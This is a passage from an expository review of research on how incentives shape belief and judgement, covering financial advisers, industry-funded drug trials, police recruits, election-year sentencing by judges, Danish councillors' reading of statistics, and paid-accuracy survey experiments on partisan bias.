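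An adviser who knew that his advice was bad would have had good reason to put his own money elsewhere. If he bought the expensive funds only so that he could tell clients he owned them too, he could have just copied his clients' holdings, which would have earned the average adviser at least one percentage point a year more. After advisers left the industry and had no clients to impress, they chased recent winners somewhat less, but they still chose actively managed funds that were about as expensive for their type as before.

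The same test can show when people do not believe their own advice. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite Levitt and Syverson (2008), who found that American estate agents keep their own houses on the market longer than their clients' houses and sell them at higher prices. The agents evidently know that waiting tends to bring a higher price. Linnainmaa and colleagues also cite Dvorak (2015), who compared the pension plans that advisory firms run for their own staff with those they design for clients. The plans were similar, but where the funds differed, the clients' funds were more expensive.

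Most of the Canadian advisers were probably sincere, but this doesn't show that commissions caused their beliefs. If ongoing commissions had sustained the beliefs, they should have weakened when the commissions stopped, and they mostly didn't. Years in the job may have made the beliefs permanent. But people who manage their own investments and earn no commission make many of the same mistakes, and Linnainmaa and colleagues note that someone who thinks fund managers cannot beat the market is unlikely to become an adviser.

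### Who paid for the trial

Medical researchers rarely make a private choice as revealing as a house purchase, so most studies of industry money look at what researchers publish. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, was for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 and 67 per cent of sponsored studies would be, respectively.

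Careless methods did not seem to be the reason. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on the standard checks, and did better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment). The company's interest could instead have affected the trial's design, the decision whether to publish it or the interpretation of the results. These possibilities have different implications for whether the people involved believed what they reported.

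A study's design can be biased even if everyone reads the evidence correctly. For example, a company can compare its drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the existing treatment. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* summarises a survey by Hughes and colleagues of trials in three major medical journals, which found that industry-funded trials more often used a placebo for comparison and more often measured a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure instead of heart attacks. The people who planned these trials may have knowingly chosen methods that favoured the sponsor, or they may have honestly preferred such methods and received funding for that reason, as in Holman and Bruner's model.

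Selective publication can mislead readers even if every author is honest. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) examines trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, where different funders had often tested the same pair of drugs. For example, Wyeth's drug Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone had paid for, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

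Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without the manufacturer's involvement. Differences in dose, trial length and type of patient explained little of this. Oostrom then added unpublished trials and could attribute most of the difference to disappointing results not being published. The difference was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide a trial. The timing is consistent with this explanation, though other things changed over the same years.

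That leaves biased interpretation, which comes closest to what Sinclair described. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, with a ratio of 0.83. Researchers might find no clear benefit in a trial, for instance, and still call the drug a promising option. Only six papers had examined this, and an author can write a conclusion to please a sponsor without believing it. Reviews of other people's trials raise the same problem. In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) were uncertain whether reviewers with a financial interest reported different results, but advised readers to treat those reviewers' conclusions with scepticism.

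A later analysis, by a team that included Lundh, found a weaker effect of sponsorship overall. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials. Commercially funded trials exaggerated the benefits of treatment by about 5 per cent on average, which could be due to chance. The exaggeration was 12 per cent in studies that looked at whether the funder could have influenced the trial, but studies that looked only at where the money came from found none.

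Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, but they want others to confirm it. If it holds up, it suggests that a company's control over a trial matters more than the gratitude or hopes of the scientists it pays. If money directly swayed researchers' judgement, it should have some effect even when the company doesn't control the trial. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. It is harder to tell from these figures whether money affected researchers' judgement, because companies may pay the whole cost of a trial when they are confident that the drug works.

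### Before and after joining

The most direct way to tell whether a job changes people's views or attracts people who already hold them is to question the same people before and after they take it. In *People and the Place*, Zubielevitch, Cheung and colleagues used a long-running New Zealand survey that measures how much people prefer some social groups to rank above others. They compared people in jobs that they say tend to reinforce such rankings, such as policing and finance, with people in jobs that they say tend to reduce them, such as social work and teaching.

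The data supported both explanations. People who favoured hierarchy were more likely to be in the first kind of job three and five years later, whatever job they had started in. People who started in the first kind of job favoured hierarchy more after one year and after five, though not clearly after three. But only 70 of the 3,452 people in the five-year comparison switched from one kind of job to the other, so the apparent effect of work comes mostly from people who stayed in the same kind of job. The two groups' views may have been diverging for reasons unrelated to their jobs.

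Goncalves and Tuttle had a better comparison for the Florida police because they could see who had applied. They followed people who passed the entrance exams and others who failed them in the same year. Both groups had wanted to be police officers, so interest in the work could not explain a difference that appeared later.

Passing raised the share of registered Republicans by 1.6 percentage points. This understates the effect of the job, because some people who failed tried again and some who passed never joined, so passing raised the chance of ever working as an officer by only 30 points. Dividing 1.6 by 0.30 gives the effect of joining, which Goncalves and Tuttle put at 5.4 points. That is about 40 per cent of the 13.7-point gap between officers and other voters, and they attribute the remaining 60 per cent to selection.

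People who pass an exam may still differ from people who fail it. In Columbus, Ohio, Goncalves and Tuttle had applicants' exact marks, so they could compare those just above the pass mark with those just below it, who should be nearly identical. This narrower comparison gave similar results. They appeared only in years when barely passing made a real difference to an applicant's chance of being hired, as one would expect if the job was the cause.

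Most recruits who changed their party registration had probably changed their minds, or at least their loyalties. Registration is a public record in Florida, so a recruit could switch parties to fit in. But he would then lose his vote in his old party's primaries, and officers also gave more money to Republican candidates and voted more often.

Pay does not seem to explain why joining the police affected recruits' party. Officers' pay does not depend on their party, and in national survey data, people who move into policing from other work take a small cut in earnings. The effect was larger in departments where more of the existing officers were Republicans, which suggests that colleagues influenced recruits. However, Florida's firefighters also lean Republican, and joining them had little or no effect on a recruit's party. Goncalves and Tuttle therefore think that something about police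 work itself contributes, such as what officers see on the job.

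## Do elections bend the judgement of judges and politicians?

Joining the police changes a recruit's colleagues, hours and what he sees every day, so it is hard to say which of these changed his politics. The effect of elections on judges is easier to isolate. A judge hears similar cases throughout her term, but voters' opinion of her sentences matters more to her as the next election approaches. Researchers can compare the sentences she gives early in her term with those she gives near its end, and selection cannot explain a difference because she is the same person in both periods. There are many such judges to study, since trial judges stand for re-election in 39 American states.

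### Longer sentences before the vote

Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, found that Pennsylvania judges gave longer sentences as their elections approached. Pennsylvania seems an unlikely place for this effect, because its judges serve ten-year terms, voters then say yes or no to another term with no opponent on the ballot, and American trial judges seldom lose their seats. The study covered 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, robbery and rape from the 1990s. It adjusted for the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended, the defendant's age, sex and race, and whether he had pleaded guilty. When Huber and Gordon also compared each judge's sentences only with others by the same judge, a man sentenced just before the vote could expect about three months more than a similar man sentenced at the start of the judge's term. The median sentence was about 12 months.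 Over all the cases, they attribute between 1,818 and 2,705 years of imprisonment to the approach of elections, depending on the method.

Judges still sentenced more harshly as elections neared when Huber and Gordon allowed for years on the bench, though the effect was smaller, so judges growing harsher with experience cannot fully explain it. Prosecutors' own campaigns cannot explain it either, because prosecutors in Pennsylvania serve four-year terms and judges in the same district face the voters in different years.

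Huber and Gordon predicted that elections would make all judges harsher, even those already harsher than their voters want, because the mistakes voters hear about are mostly lenient ones. If a man leaves prison after a short sentence and robs someone, newspapers, police unions and victims' families publicise it, but hardly anyone outside his family notices if he serves five years for a crime that deserved three. In 1986, a Chicago judge lost an election after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer.

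The Pennsylvania sentences fit this prediction. Even the most punitive judge in the sample would have added an estimated two and a half months over a term, though this estimate relies on guessing punitiveness from a judge's age, sex and experience as a prosecutor. The increase was also largest in liberal districts, where sentences start out shorter. If sentences rose because all judges are more lenient than their voters, the increase should have been largest in conservative districts.

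So an election gives these judges a directional goal. Voters could in principle reward accurate sentencing, but each has little reason to study a judge's record. Huber and Gordon describe an experiment by Roberts and Edwards in which almost all the people who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one. Far fewer people thought the sentence too lenient when they had read a fuller account of the court proceedings, but a judge who wants votes has to satisfy the people who read the newspaper.

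Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found a similar pattern in Washington State, where judges serve four-year terms and may face an opponent. For murder, rape, robbery and assault, sentences were 6.8 months longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning, or about 10 per cent of the average sentence.

The electoral calendar provides a good check on the cause. A judge in Washington whom nobody has challenged by the filing deadline in late July is safe. Unchallenged judges' sentences fell after July, although candidates for governor and attorney general campaign until November. Sentences from judges who were about to retire did not clearly rise in their last term, although the same judges' sentences had risen in earlier terms, when the judges wanted to keep their seats. Sentences for less serious crimes, which are less likely to lose a judge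 votes, did not clearly rise either.

### States without a clear cycle

Most of this research had covered a few states, one at a time. In *Rules Versus Norms*, Dippel and Poyker (2021) collected sentencing records from ten states and analysed them the same way. They again found longer sentences before elections in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, which other researchers had already studied. In the other six states where judges face voters (Georgia, Kentucky, Minnesota, Alabama, Tennessee and Colorado), they found no statistically clear increase. In Virginia, where the legislature appoints judges, sentences were if anything shorter before reappointment.

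It is less certain that the six states have no cycle at all. In an earlier version, *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?* (2019, revised 2020), Dippel and Poyker considered the data good enough to rule out a cycle in Georgia, Kentucky and Minnesota, but inconclusive for the other three. Yet in the 2021 version, Kentucky's estimate of 0.3 months has a standard error of almost 9 months, so its cycle could be larger than Washington's. None of the six estimates differs significantly from Washington's. The best evidence that states differ is that Georgia and Minnesota clearly have smaller cycles than Pennsylvania.

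Dippel and Poyker's explanation is that judges have less to fear in some states than in others. Challengers ran in 38 per cent of judicial elections in North Carolina but only 10 per cent in Minnesota. When they pooled the ten states, the share of races with a challenger predicted the size of the cycle better than the formal rules did, such as whether candidates ran under a party label. Their estimate was roughly

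extra months before an election = −3.6 + 0.28 × percentage of races with a challenger

This implies about seven extra months in a state like North Carolina and none in a state like Minnesota. However, the estimate for North Carolina alone was only three months, and judges in Kentucky and Tennessee face challengers at least as often as judges in Washington do. Pennsylvania is also hard to fit into this pattern, because nobody can run against a sitting judge there once she has won her first election, so Dippel and Poyker had to count votes against keeping a judge as a kind of challenge.

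They call this evidence suggestive rather than causal, which seems right with ten states. The idea is still plausible. One judge told them that lawyers in the judge's state frown on challenging an incumbent, while a judge in another state described unrestrained competition. Judges can worry about an opponent without having one. In Berdejó and Yuchtman's data, only 39 of the 456 judges who filed for re-election faced a primary contest.

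### A changed mind or only a changed sentence?

A sentence, like an adviser's recommendation, is a decision, so a judge can pass one that she thinks is too long. She might do this to win votes. Or she might come to see the crime as worse than she would have two years earlier. The election might also affect her sentences even if she doesn't want to please anyone, because she is anxious about losing her job or because the police bring different cases when the sheriff is also campaigning.

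North Carolina's unusual rules make it possible to test the last explanation. Voters there elect a judge in one district, but every six months the state's chief justice moves her to another court in the region. Districts hold their judicial elections in different years. In *Electoral Sentencing Cycles*, Abrams, Galbiati and colleagues (2019) used these moves to compare judges who faced an opponent. A judge who is worried about her seat is still worried when she moves, but they assume that her own voters pay attention only to the sentences she passes at home.

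| Where the judge is sitting | Anxious about her own seat | Judicial election in that district | Her own voters watching | Sentences about a year before her election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home district | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30 days longer |
| Another district with a contested election | Yes | Yes | No | No clear change |
| Another district without one | Yes | No | No | No clear change |

The average sentence was about 380 days. The same judges did not become clearly harsher away from home, so neither anxiety nor the general atmosphere of an election seems to be the cause. Sentences at home also changed little when the judge had no opponent. Incumbents won only 44 per cent of contested elections, so judges with an opponent had reason to worry.

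The increase came mainly from sentences for serious crimes. In a summary for VoxEU, Abrams and colleagues report that the longest sentences grew by up to 100 days. They found no increase for women or juveniles, perhaps because being tough on them wins fewer votes. The published version, *Electoral Sentencing Cycles* (2023), reports the same contrast between sentences in judges' home districts and elsewhere.

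Abrams and colleagues conclude that judges lengthen sentences strategically to please voters. Their results are strong evidence that elections don't change judges' general views on punishment. If an approaching election persuaded a judge that robbers deserve more time in prison, she would presumably still think so when she heard cases fifty miles away. The sudden drop in sentence length after Washington's filing deadline also suggests that judges' views hadn't changed. Student debaters, by contrast, kept most of their new beliefs the day after their debate, when they no longer had to defend them.

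But a judge could also deceive herself one case at a time. When sentencing a robber in her home district, where leniency could lose her the election, she might notice the knife and the frightened cashier, while in another district she might notice that the robber was nineteen and had no record. She would be sincere both times, and her sentences would still follow the pattern that Abrams and colleagues found. Comparing sentences at home and away shows that voters influence judges, but not whether the judges know it.

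Washington's sentencing rules made this kind of self-deception possible. A judge who wanted to exceed the recommended range had to find that the case involved aggravating circumstances. Berdejó and Yuchtman found that judges exceeded the range about 50% more often at the end of the electoral cycle than at the beginning. When they recalculated the sentences with each one capped at the top of the range, most of the cycle in sentence length disappeared. So judges lengthened sentences largely by finding aggravating circumstances more often. Some may have invented a pretext, while others may have believed the circumstances were aggravating, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict.

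Separating the two would require measuring judges' beliefs. For example, researchers could ask judges early and late in their terms to estimate how likely each offender is to commit another crime, and reward them for accuracy. The sentencing studies used court records, which don't include such estimates.

Part of the change may come from bargaining between lawyers rather than from the judge's reasoning. Lawyers settled 97 per cent of the North Carolina cases by plea bargain, with the judge approving the result. If both sides know that the judge faces an election, the prosecutor can hold out for a longer sentence and the defence lawyer may advise the client to accept it. The records also don't show which sentences were mistaken. Huber and Gordon point out that judges may be too harsh before elections or too lenient after them.

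### Politicians and a table of numbers

Biased reasoning is easier to detect when a question has a correct answer. In November 2014, researchers emailed all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors, and 954 took part in a series of experiments. The councillors first said whether they preferred public or private organisations to provide public services, a long-running dispute in Danish politics. Later they saw a table showing how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two schools, and said which school had done better. They had to work out for themselves that 84 per cent of parents were satisfied with one school and 75 per cent with the other.

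When the table labelled the schools A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors chose correctly, and their politics made no difference. Other councillors saw the same numbers with the schools labelled public and private. In these groups and in a similar test about road maintenance, 84 to 98 per cent of councillors chose correctly when the result most strongly supported their views, but only 38 to 61 per cent did when it most strongly contradicted them. A sample of about a thousand ordinary Danes showed a similar bias over schools, but not over roads.

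The researchers expected more evidence to help. In another test, councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, using one, three or five sets of figures that all favoured the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set to 50 with five. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public provider was better, but that increase could be due to chance. Among people who already liked the correct answer, 77 per cent got it right with one set and 92 per cent with five, while opponents did about as badly with five sets as with one.

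Nobody paid the councillors to be accurate, so some may have answered wrongly out of loyalty to one side, which is called expressive responding. Others may have relied on what they already knew about public and private services. That would be sensible in ordinary life, but they were asked to judge by the table alone.

In the same weeks, 889 councillors compared two providers of care for elderly people, and some of them learned in advance that they would have to justify their answer to someone who disagreed. Having to justify a judgement often makes people more careful. Here it had opposite effects on politicians and the public:

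| | Correct when the result opposed their views | Correct when it suited their views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Councillors, no justification** | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| **Councillors, justification** | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| **Public, no justification** | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| **Public, justification** | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

The improvement among the public was only marginally significant, but the public and the councillors clearly responded differently. Laziness does not seem to explain the councillors' result, because in a separate experiment two years later, councillors who had to justify their choice of school spent 21 per cent longer reading the figures than those who did not.

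The written justifications suggest how they used the effort. Experienced councillors usually cited the satisfaction figures when these supported their side, but turned more often to other considerations, such as fairness or staff training, when the figures went against them. A councillor who has spent years in debates is good at defending her party's policy, and may take "justify your answer" as a request to do so.

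### Officials who listened to experts

Lee (2021) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, where he showed state and local policy makers in the United States what experts had established about three policy disputes. Some of the findings were more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. The policy makers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whichever side it favoured. Lee notes that officials have a reason to get the facts right, because their decisions affect the people they represent.

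The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The Danes had to work out the answer from raw numbers, so they could make a convenient mistake, whereas Lee told his policy makers what the experts had concluded. People can also change their views in the right direction and still be biased, like the investor who lowered her opinion of her company's drug too little after a bad trial.

Opponents may also remain far apart after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a policy works and another puts it at 80 per cent. Both then read a finding that is three times as likely if the policy works. If they judge it fairly, they will move to 43 and 92 per cent, still 49 points apart. In another paper, *More Accurate, but No Less Polarized* (2021), Lee and three colleagues compared the factual beliefs of American officials with those of the public.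 Officials knew more than the public, but officials from opposing parties disagreed about the facts as much as their voters did.

### The seat or the person

There is strong evidence that electoral stakes change judges' decisions, because the same judge becomes harsher when her seat is at risk and stops being harsher when it is safe. The evidence that they change how politicians read evidence is much weaker, because no one varied how much the politicians had to fear from voters. The councillors read their tables a year after one election and three years before the next, and their seats did not depend on their answers. Ordinary Danes, who had no seats to lose, misread the school figures in much the same way. Most of the bias in these experiments therefore probably comes from strong political opinions, which also lead many people to run for office.

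The justification experiment offers the best evidence that holding political office has an effect beyond that of being politically engaged. Among the public, the request to justify their answers helped the most politically interested people most, so political engagement alone is unlikely to explain why politicians responded badly to it. Among the councillors, the request increased bias only in those who had been in office for at least five years, and made no difference to those first elected the year before.

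Politicians seem to learn this on the job, but elections may also select for it. The experienced councillors had been re-elected at least once, and voters and parties may prefer to keep people who never give ground rather than newcomers who openly consider the other side's figures. Researchers would have to follow the same councillors over several years to tell whether individuals change or the more open ones leave. To isolate the effect of fearing lost votes, they could compare councillors who plan to run again with those about to retire, as Berdejó and Yuchtman did with judges.

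Elections can also encourage accuracy. In a field experiment published in 2015, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent some American state legislators letters warning that false statements could damage their reputations and chances of re-election. These legislators were less likely than others to receive a bad rating from fact-checkers afterwards. The letters made them more careful about what they said in public, which they could do without changing their beliefs.

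## Does being paid to be right improve reasoning?

The letters that Nyhan and Reifler sent gave legislators something to lose by being wrong. Many people always face that risk in their work. A bookmaker who misjudges a horse loses money, and a translator who misreads a contract may lose the client. These incentives are external, but they reward accuracy and favour no particular answer, so one might expect these people to reason better than someone with nothing at stake.

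The economist Bryan Caplan argues that if people reason carefully only when mistakes are expensive, they will reason badly about politics, because one vote almost never decides an election. Suppose a tariff would cost a man $5,000 over his lifetime, and his vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding whether it becomes law. Voting for it out of party loyalty costs him, on average, a twentieth of a cent. In a blog post, *The Myth of the Rational Voter: Experimental Edition*, Caplan calls his theory "rational irrationality". In this theory, the man sincerely believes in the tariff, but he would examine the belief more carefully if errors cost him more.

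Whether a larger penalty for being wrong would help someone who mistakenly believes in a tariff depends on why he is wrong. If he believes in it because he enjoys the belief, a penalty gives him a reason to stop. If he is wrong because trade economics is difficult, a penalty makes the mistake more painful without showing him how to avoid it.

### Errors that nobody wants

In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues studied errors that people have no motive to make. They offered 1,236 students in Nairobi a bonus for correctly answering questions that people often get wrong. Some students could earn $1.30, a standard laboratory payment, and others $130, more than a typical student in the group received in a month. Each student had already answered a different kind of question without a bonus.

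In one of the four tasks, students estimated how likely a woman was to have breast cancer if her screening result was positive. One per cent of the women screened at age 40 have the disease. The test is positive for 80 per cent of women who have it and 9.6 per cent of women who don't. People usually give far too high an answer because they neglect how rare the disease is. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 103 positive results, or 7.8 per cent, belong to women with cancer. Students earned the bonus if their answer was within two percentage points of the correct one.

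The $130 bonus made students work harder, but barely more accurate. They took about 40 per cent longer to answer than students offered $1.30, who took no longer than students offered nothing. They still got between 40 and 90 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Enke and colleagues used six sets of questions, and in five they could not distinguish the results for the two bonuses. The experiment was large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task.

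The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but checking it shows that the total would be $1.20. A second look is enough to correct this mistake, but it helps much less with the screening question if a student doesn't know how to combine the three percentages. Kunda had made the same point about accuracy goals in general.

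Experts had expected bonuses to improve performance more than they did. Enke and colleagues asked 68 professional experimental economists and Harvard students trained in the field to predict the results. On average, they expected a standard bonus to improve performance by 25 per cent over no bonus, and the very large bonus to improve it by another 25 per cent over the standard one. The students in Nairobi may have judged the effect of money better, since those offered $130 were no more confident in their answers than the others.

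They also had to answer on the spot. A doctor whose income depended on interpreting test results could take a course or ask a statistician, so a stake that lasts for years may help more than one large bonus. It may also do harm that a short experiment would miss, since rewards can weaken people's interest in a task. Money also seems to help when people only need to search their memories. Nieman Lab's *Are people more likely to accurately evaluate misinformation* describes a 2008 study in which 1,200 Americans were asked questions about politics. A promise of $1 for each correct answer raised accuracy by 11 per cent.

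### Errors that people may want

In surveys, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) suspected that many of these people were "cheerleading", which means giving answers to show support for their party rather than to report what they believed.

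In their model, people like giving answers that are true, that earn money or that flatter their party. Take a Democrat who must choose between two answers. Let p be the probability she gives to the answer that flatters her party, c the pleasure she takes in giving it, and I the payment for a correct answer. Both c and I are measured in units of the satisfaction of giving an answer she is sure is true. She will give the flattering answer whenever

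c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the flattering answer is right, and c is 0.5. Without payment, the right-hand side is 0.4, so she cheers for her party. A payment worth 1 raises it to 0.8, so she says what she believes. But if she has no idea which answer is right, she puts p at 50 per cent, and the right-hand side is zero however much the researchers pay. The other answer is no more likely to win her the money, so she may as well cheer. For this reason, Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for admitting that they didn't know.

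Payment more than halved the average gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. In the first experiment, where each correct answer earned entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, the gap fell from 11.8 to 5.3 per cent of the answer scale. In the second, it fell from 14.5 to 5.8 per cent when only correct answers earned money, and to 2.8 per cent when "don't know" earned money too.

The last figure probably exaggerates how much people had been cheering. Malka and Adelman (2022) point out in their review, *Expressive Survey Responding*, that the unpaid group had no "don't know" option, so some of its members may have guessed honestly, based on how much they trusted each party. When similar people in the paid group chose "don't know", as nearly half did, the researchers counted them as neutral. Malka and Adelman also report that paying for correct answers brought Democrats' and Republicans'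 answers closer together but did not make them more accurate.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked people to estimate economic statistics. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the person's party minus the percentage that erred against it. In one study, payment reduced bias from 12.9 to 8.1 points, though the drop was only marginally significant. In another, payment reduced it from 9.9 to 3.8, and asking people to be accurate reduced it to 3.4. Neither payment nor the request for accuracy reduced bias when the researchers reminded people that George W. Bush, a Republican, had been president at the time.

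*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments on how people judge news headlines. In the first, 462 Americans judged whether each of 16 headlines was accurate, and half of them could earn up to $1 for correct answers. Bias towards headlines that suited their own party was 31 per cent smaller among those offered the bonus, but their accuracy was only slightly higher, at an average of 11.0 correct answers compared with 10.4 for the others. Nearly all the improvement came from true headlines that suited the opposing party, which people judged accurate 52 per cent of the time with the bonus and 38 per cent without it. The bonus did not make people better at rejecting false headlines.

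In the second experiment, some people could earn a bonus for identifying which stories their political allies would like. This bonus made people worse at telling true stories from false ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 8, people with only the accuracy bonus scored 3.0, while those who could earn both bonuses scored 2.4. People with no bonus scored 2.0 and those paid only to predict what their allies would like scored 1.8, but that difference could be due to chance. The second bonus gave people a different question to think about, though it didn't reward them for believing false stories. Similarly, an editor whose job is to know what readers will click on might stop asking whether a story is true.

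The largest recent effect comes from inflation forecasts. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans in September 2024, two months before Donald Trump won the presidential election, and about 1,000 in March 2025, two months after he took office. About half of the second group had also taken the first survey. When the payment didn't depend on accuracy, Democrats' average forecast for the coming year rose from 1.7 to 11.6 per cent between the surveys. Republicans' average fell from 6.0 per cent to minus 2.1, meaning they expected prices to fall.

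Other participants could earn up to $10, paid a year later, depending on how close their forecasts came to actual inflation. This offer reduced the gap between the two parties' forecasts by about 70 per cent, and the averages no longer differed significantly. The paid participants' forecasts were also closer to those of professionals. Rholes and Wabitsch conclude, in a preliminary draft, that most of the disagreement was "cheap talk", meaning that people had said things they didn't believe because they had nothing to lose by it.

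### When the gap survives

Other researchers have found that payment leaves most of the disagreement in place. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) suspected that earlier experiments had relied too much on familiar claims, since people who have already heard the truth can give it when paid. To test people on unfamiliar claims, they wrote tweet-length summaries of 20 politically charged findings from academic journals and reversed the findings in half of them. Liberals and conservatives then judged which were true.

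In one experiment, people earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, which reduced partisan bias by about a third. In the next, the stake was $1.50 each way, and bias fell by only 22 per cent. People paid in this second experiment accepted 64 per cent of the true claims that suited their politics and 39 per cent of the true claims that didn't, compared with 63 and 33 per cent for people who weren't paid.

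To test whether people were unsure and used their politics to break ties, Stein and colleagues ran a third experiment in which participants could play safe by calling a claim false, which neither earned nor lost money. In one version, correctly calling a claim true earned 50 cents and wrongly calling it true lost $1.50, so saying "true" made sense only for someone more than 75 per cent sure. Most of the bias remained, and they conclude that many people held their mistaken beliefs with confidence. Some participants may not have worked out when to play safe, but their answers are hard to explain as cheering for their party, since each wrong "true" lost them so much money.

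Payment also narrows partisan gaps less on the questions Americans argue about most. The gaps in Bullock's and Prior's main experiments were already small, because few people have strong feelings about, say, how much the government spends on servicing its debt. Malka and Adelman contrast these experiments with two studies by Peterson and Iyengar. One covered subjects such as whether scientists agree that humans are warming the planet and whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Gaps of 30 to 50 percentage points were common, and payment reduced them by about a third on average. The other covered the origins, risks and effects of COVID-19. Paying either 25 cents or a dollar per answer did not reduce those gaps.

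An experiment by Matthew Graham conflicts more directly with the inflation study. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans in April and May 2025 to predict economic statistics that the government had not yet released. He offered some of them $2 for naming the correct figure. Those offered the bonus spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but they were still divided by party. Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive about the economy than Democrats without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a drop that could be due to chance.

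The two experiments took place within weeks of each other and recruited people through the same website, so the form of payment may explain part of the difference. Rholes and Wabitsch paid people according to how close they came, so a wild forecast reduced their pay. Graham paid a bonus only for the exact figure. Someone who doubted that she could name it had little to lose by cheering, like the Democrat in Bullock's model who has no idea which answer is right. But Graham also asked participants to write down their thoughts before they answered, and he found little difference between the reasons people gave with and without the bonus, which suggests that most of them believed what they said.

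In *Partisan Expressive Responding*, Graham (2026) reanalysed data from 44 American studies that had tried various ways to reduce expressive responding. The average gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was 19 per cent of the answer scale without these measures and 14 per cent with them, a reduction of about a quarter. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap by about a third, more than most methods did. These averages suggest that the inflation result and the 80 per cent reduction that Bullock's team found are both unusual.

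The effect also varies by subject. In a 2024 experiment, *Do you really believe that?*, Republicans and Democrats who could earn money for accuracy gave similar estimates of global warming, although their stated attitudes differed. On race and crime, their paid estimates matched their stated attitudes. Graham and Yair (2023) studied the claim that fraud cost Trump the 2020 election and found little sign that people who endorsed it were pretending. About half were confident it was true, and the rest thought it probably was.

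### Lying or not thinking

When payment does narrow a gap, there are two likely explanations. People may have known the truth but misreported it until they were paid to be accurate. Or they may have given the first answer that came to mind, influenced by their loyalties, and the money made them think again. For example, a Democrat asked about the economy under a Republican president might think of her cousin's redundancy and sincerely answer "terrible". If she is paid $2 for a correct answer, she might also remember that the restaurants in her town are full, and give a more favourable answer just as sincerely.

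Some people do misreport what they believe. In 2017, Schaffner and Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's first inauguration and at Trump's, and asked which crowd was larger. Obama's was plainly larger. According to Malka and Adelman, 15 per cent of Trump voters chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton voters. So many Trump voters are unlikely to have misread the photographs. But 85 per cent of them answered correctly, and few political questions are as easy as this one.

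Caplan thinks the explanation is usually intellectual laziness. He finds it implausible that people who seem so righteous about politics are deliberately deceiving the interviewer, but he regards the results of Bullock's team as equally consistent with both explanations.

Khanna and Sood (2018) found a way to separate biased reasoning from misreporting. They gave people figures on whether a policy had worked and then asked what the figures showed. As Graham describes the design, people learned only after reading the question that a correct answer would earn them money. By then, they had already had a chance to reach a convenient conclusion, but the money still gave them a reason not to misreport it. The method resembles the experiments that varied when advisers learned about their commission. It is convincing only for the first question in a survey, because people then expect payment for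 the next one. The offer could also prompt some people to reconsider the figures.

When the figures contradicted people's politics, payment raised the share of correct answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points across six comparisons, but only three of the increases were statistically significant. Misreporting therefore seems to explain only a few of the wrong answers. Khanna and Sood also found that people who correctly reported unwelcome figures tended to dismiss the evidence as unreliable.

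Peterson and Iyengar tested the other explanation, that payment makes people reason more fairly, by letting people choose a source to consult before they answered. Fairer reasoning might have led them to choose less partisan sources, but Graham reports that payment did not change their choices. That favours misreporting as the explanation for the part of the gap that payment removed, although people could have read the same sources more carefully. Graham's own review found no support for either explanation in a test that he expected to support both. He expected the measures he reviewed to work better on strong partisans, who should have more reason to cheer for their party and to think in its favour, and on educated people, who should know better which answer helps their side. The measures did not clearly work better on either group.

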